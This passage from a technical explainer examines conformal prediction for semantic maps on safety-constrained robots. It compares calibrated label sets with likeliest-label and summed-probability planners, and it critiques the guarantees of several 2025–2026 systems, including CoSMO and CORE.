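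probability ≥ 1 − ŝ

With 19 calibration buildings, a 75% target uses the 15th score and a 90% target uses the 18th. If those scores are 0.60 and 0.85, the results for the cell above are as follows.

| Target | ŝ | Lowest probability kept | Labels kept | Open to a robot that must avoid spills? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.40 | floor | yes |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.15 | floor, spill | no |

"Floor" is still by far the most likely label, but at the 90% target the map also keeps "spill" as a possible label, so the robot stays off the cell.

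If the new building comes from the same source as the 19 calibration buildings, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are ranked. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th calibration score. When that happens, no true label in the building falls below 0.15, so every cell's set contains its true label.

The score covers many paths because a robot with a calibrated map takes different routes from the robot that collected the data and sees objects from new angles. Dixit and colleagues tested a calibration based on the average error over viewpoints, and it missed obstacles more often than allowed at every level they tried. Using the worst error avoids this, but a single badly labelled cell determines the score of a whole building, which makes the sets larger.

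### What the guarantee covers

Sundarsingh and colleagues give each category a distance that the robot must keep, and the planner uses the largest distance among the labels in a cell's set. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, every cell the robot has measured has its true label in its set at every step until the robot reaches its goal, whatever route it takes. Under further assumptions, the robot also reaches the goal and keeps all the required distances with at least that probability.

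The probability is over the random choice of both the calibration environments and the new one. This guarantee is much stronger than having 90% of cells right, because it covers a whole run. But it is an average over environments, so a robot that visits a different warehouse every day can expect correct sets in about nine out of ten. A household robot stays in one home, and if its sets are wrong there, it may break the same rule every day.

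The guarantee also depends on which calibration environments happen to be drawn, so the researchers use a stricter version that holds for a fixed calibration set with 90% confidence. With their 50 environments, this version can support a guarantee of at most 0.1^(1/50), or 95.5%. They also ran a real robot at a 99% setting, which would require at least 99 environments even under the simpler formula.

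The second part of the guarantee assumes that the robot knows its own position, objects stay still, and the sensor sees in every direction and returns a reading for everything in range. It also assumes that the planner finds a route if one exists and that, if none exists, the robot can eventually shrink the label sets by exploring. The guarantee doesn't cover a person walking around, or a wine glass that the depth camera fails to register, since a cell in range without a reading counts as free space.

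### A person among the trees

Each simulated test environment measured 70 by 25 metres and contained a car, a truck, a person and nine trees. The robot had to stay at least 4 metres from the person, 2 metres from the truck, 1 metre from the car and 0.5 metres from the trees. The person was often near the trees and partly hidden by them. Calibration used ten paths per environment because the robot could not drive every possible path.

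They compared their planner with two that treat the map's probabilities as accurate. One uses only the most likely label. The other adds labels, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches the target coverage. As *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains, this second method achieves that coverage if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, which is often unrealistic.

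| Planner | Target | Every true label kept | Goal reached, distances kept | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Summed probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
| Likeliest label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

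The conformal sets came close to their targets. The shortfall at 95% was about one of the 61 test environments. Missions succeeded more often than maps did, probably because a wrong label does harm only near the robot's route.

Most of the other planners' failures involved objects that were partly hidden. In one case the most likely label for the person was "tree", so the robot kept 0.5 metres away instead of 4. The summed set also contained only "tree", while the conformal set contained "tree", "person" and "free space".

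This caution makes the paths longer. At the 95% target, the conformal planner's average path was 53% longer than the average path planned using the most likely label. When both planners' paths averaged 69.7 metres, the conformal planner succeeded in 95.1% of runs and the summing planner in 93.3%, but 61 environments are too few to establish a difference that small. Calibration therefore doesn't clearly improve the routes, but it makes the target a meaningful guide to the success rate, whereas the summing planner succeeded in only 75% of runs when its target was 85%.

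### Labels that nobody calibrated

These tests used a fixed list of labels: person, car, truck, tree and free space. The list has no correct label for a dog, so the guarantee doesn't apply to dogs.

The guarantee also depends on what the people who labelled the calibration data meant by each word. If they labelled a sheepskin "blanket" but its owner calls it a rug, the map satisfies the guarantee by keeping "blanket" for that cell, and a robot told to avoid rugs drives over it. More calibration data labelled the same way wouldn't fix this.

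Adding "dog" to the list can also break the calibration for the existing labels. Under softmax, every new label takes a share of the probability from the others. A true label with a raw score of 2 gets 0.88 against one competitor with a score of 0, but only 0.71 against three. A threshold of 0.8 would keep it in the first case and drop it in the second. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, found that the coverage of such a threshold fell from 100% to 0% as the list grew from one label to four. (The 100% means little, since softmax always gives a lone label a probability of 1.)

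Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, found the same problem in open-vocabulary models that label every pixel. They calibrated each model to miss the true label at no more than 10% of an image's pixels on average. When they expanded the list from 150 to 845 names, the miss rate rose to between 13.8% and 15.4% for four of the five models. One cause is that some models keep only the 256 best-scoring names in each part of the image, so a new name can displace a correct one. The size of the label sets gave little indication of the higher miss rate. In one model, the sets grew from 1.91 to 2.16 labels per pixel, but meeting the target would have required 3.47.

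Their remedy is to score each name against a fixed bank of reference names instead of the user's current list, so adding a rule about dogs does not change the score for "person". The converted models met the target in every test, but one took 3.7 times as long to run, which could be a problem on a moving robot.

Detectors that return boxes were less affected. OWLv2 scores each query separately, so it doesn't need the remedy. Grounding DINO's threshold still worked when the list grew from 80 names to 1,204. Converting Grounding DINO made it about six times faster on the long list, but its top answer was then right for about 15% of the added objects, down from between 24% and 34%.

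This protection covers only the names that were on the list during calibration. For names added later, Munim and colleagues can guarantee an average miss rate if the calibrated names are a random sample of the names people may request, but calibrated names are usually the common ones. When the researchers started from the standard lists, one model missed 18% to 22% of an added name's pixels on average, despite a 10% target. They also prove that if nothing is known about the new names, any method with a 10% guarantee must keep every label at least 90% of the time. A robot would then have to treat the whole floor as forbidden whenever any one label was forbidden.

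An average over pixels can also hide the loss of a small object such as a vase, as OpenLex3D's count of points can.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, calibrate the boxes themselves. They compute a margin for each of a box's four coordinates and divide the permitted error among them, so a 10% target allows 2.5% for each. They also build a set of possible classes for the object and account for it in the margins. The margins don't help with objects the detector misses, because those objects have no box to enlarge.

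### When the new building is different

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested their 90% threshold in environments unlike the calibration ones, with one to ten randomly placed trees and dawn or dusk light. The share of runs in which every true label stayed in its set fell from 90.2% to 80.3%. The robot still completed 93.4% of its missions, but the theorem no longer guaranteed this. The number and arrangement of trees seemed to matter more than the light.

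They leave changed conditions to future work on more robust forms of conformal prediction. If exploring doesn't open a route, they suggest lowering the target until one appears. This may weaken the guarantee more than the new target indicates, because choosing case by case among separately calibrated sets can break coverage, as Munim and colleagues note.

CoSMO instead adjusts the threshold while the robot drives. It stores an image embedding for each cell and keeps every label whose text embedding is close enough, so adding a label doesn't change the scores of the others. A person or a larger model, called the "expert", supplies the true labels of nearby cells after a short delay. If any true label was missing from its cell's set, the software lowers the allowed failure rate by 0.045, which enlarges the sets. Otherwise, it raises the rate by 0.005. The two adjustments balance when a true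 label is missing in one step out of ten.

This guarantee holds on average over many steps, whereas the one from Sundarsingh and colleagues covers whole runs. A 10% error rate would allow 20 bad steps in a run of 200. The guarantee also assumes that the expert is right, and it applies only once an object's label is on the list, which starts empty. If no known label fits a cell, the robot adds no extra margin there. Wang and colleagues show that using the largest margin for such cells would extend the guarantee to them. The guarantee still wouldn't cover a dog that looks enough like a cushion to get the cushion's margin.

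CoSMO was tested in 2,195 simulated searches for objects in homes. A run ended whenever the robot came closer than the required distance to an object that had one, such as a table or cabinet.

| Planner | Came too close | Found all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary obstacle avoidance | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Likeliest label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Largest margin around everything | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CoSMO, perfect expert | 9.8% | 13.8% |
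| CoSMO, Grounding DINO as expert | 10.5% | 16.5% |

CoSMO was nearly as safe as putting the largest margin around everything, and it found its targets more often. Its advantage over using only the most likely label is less certain with a realistic expert. In a separate set of 330 runs with an 80% target, CoSMO with Grounding DINO came too close in 13.0% of runs, compared with 12.4% for the most likely label.

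On a real four-legged robot, CoSMO's label sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, while the single most likely label was right only 58.1% of the time. The robot still came too close to something in five of 30 runs, so average label coverage of about 90% doesn't mean that 90% of runs are safe.

### CORE: rules inferred from the camera image

CORE, the system that Ravichandran and colleagues presented in February 2026, opens a cell if at least half of the points in it look safe, and keeps no set of possible labels. If seven points in a cell look like floor and two look like a spill, CORE leaves the cell open, whereas the conformal map in the earlier example closed it at the 90% target.

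CORE's vision-language model receives only general guidance and proposes safe and unsafe regions for each camera view, using four operators.

| Operator | Area it selects in the image | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| ON(floor) | the surface | places to drive |
| NEAR(table) | only the object, despite the name | solid obstacles |
| AROUND(wet floor sign) | the object and a border of about 25 pixels | hazards and people |
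| BETWEEN(cones) | everything the group encloses | barriers |

The software subtracts the unsafe regions from the safe ones, so within a single image an unsafe label always wins.

The tests simulated a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the planner directed the robot to go somewhere it shouldn't, such as past a line of cones or close to a forklift.

| Source of the rules | Harmless runs completed | Unsafe plans prevented |
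|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Language model, before seeing the place | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The large gap between CORE and the language model is good evidence that the rules need to come from what the robot sees. In one hospital run, CORE's model missed a clearly visible wet floor sign. It listed a bin and a table as obstacles but no hazards. It recognized the sign in the other four runs of that task.

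To account for such errors, Ravichandran and colleagues estimate how often the model detects an unsafe region in a single look. It succeeded 85% of the time on 100 images, but their calculation uses a more cautious 75%. At 0.35 metres per second, the robot takes about 11 seconds to travel 4 metres, which they count as three looks. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the region in all three looks is 0.25³, or 1.6%. They base their guarantee that 90% of trajectories stay safe on this estimate.

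The guarantee is weaker than it first appears. The main text reserves a third of the permitted risk for situations that the model can't handle, but the calculation in the appendix reserves none. The researchers acknowledge there that this isn't conservative. If the model always fails in a quarter of situations and never in the rest, the guarantee drops to 75%. The model also averages 4.37 seconds per look, so the robot has time for only two looks in 11 seconds, which raises the chance of missing the hazard to 6.3%.

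Preventing 28 of 30 unsafe plans is consistent with the 90% figure, but a system with a true rate of 85% would prevent at least 28 about one time in seven. The 100 images came from the researchers' own test setup. In a building with unfamiliar warning signs, the detection rate could be well below 75%, and an engineer would have to label new images from that building to measure it.
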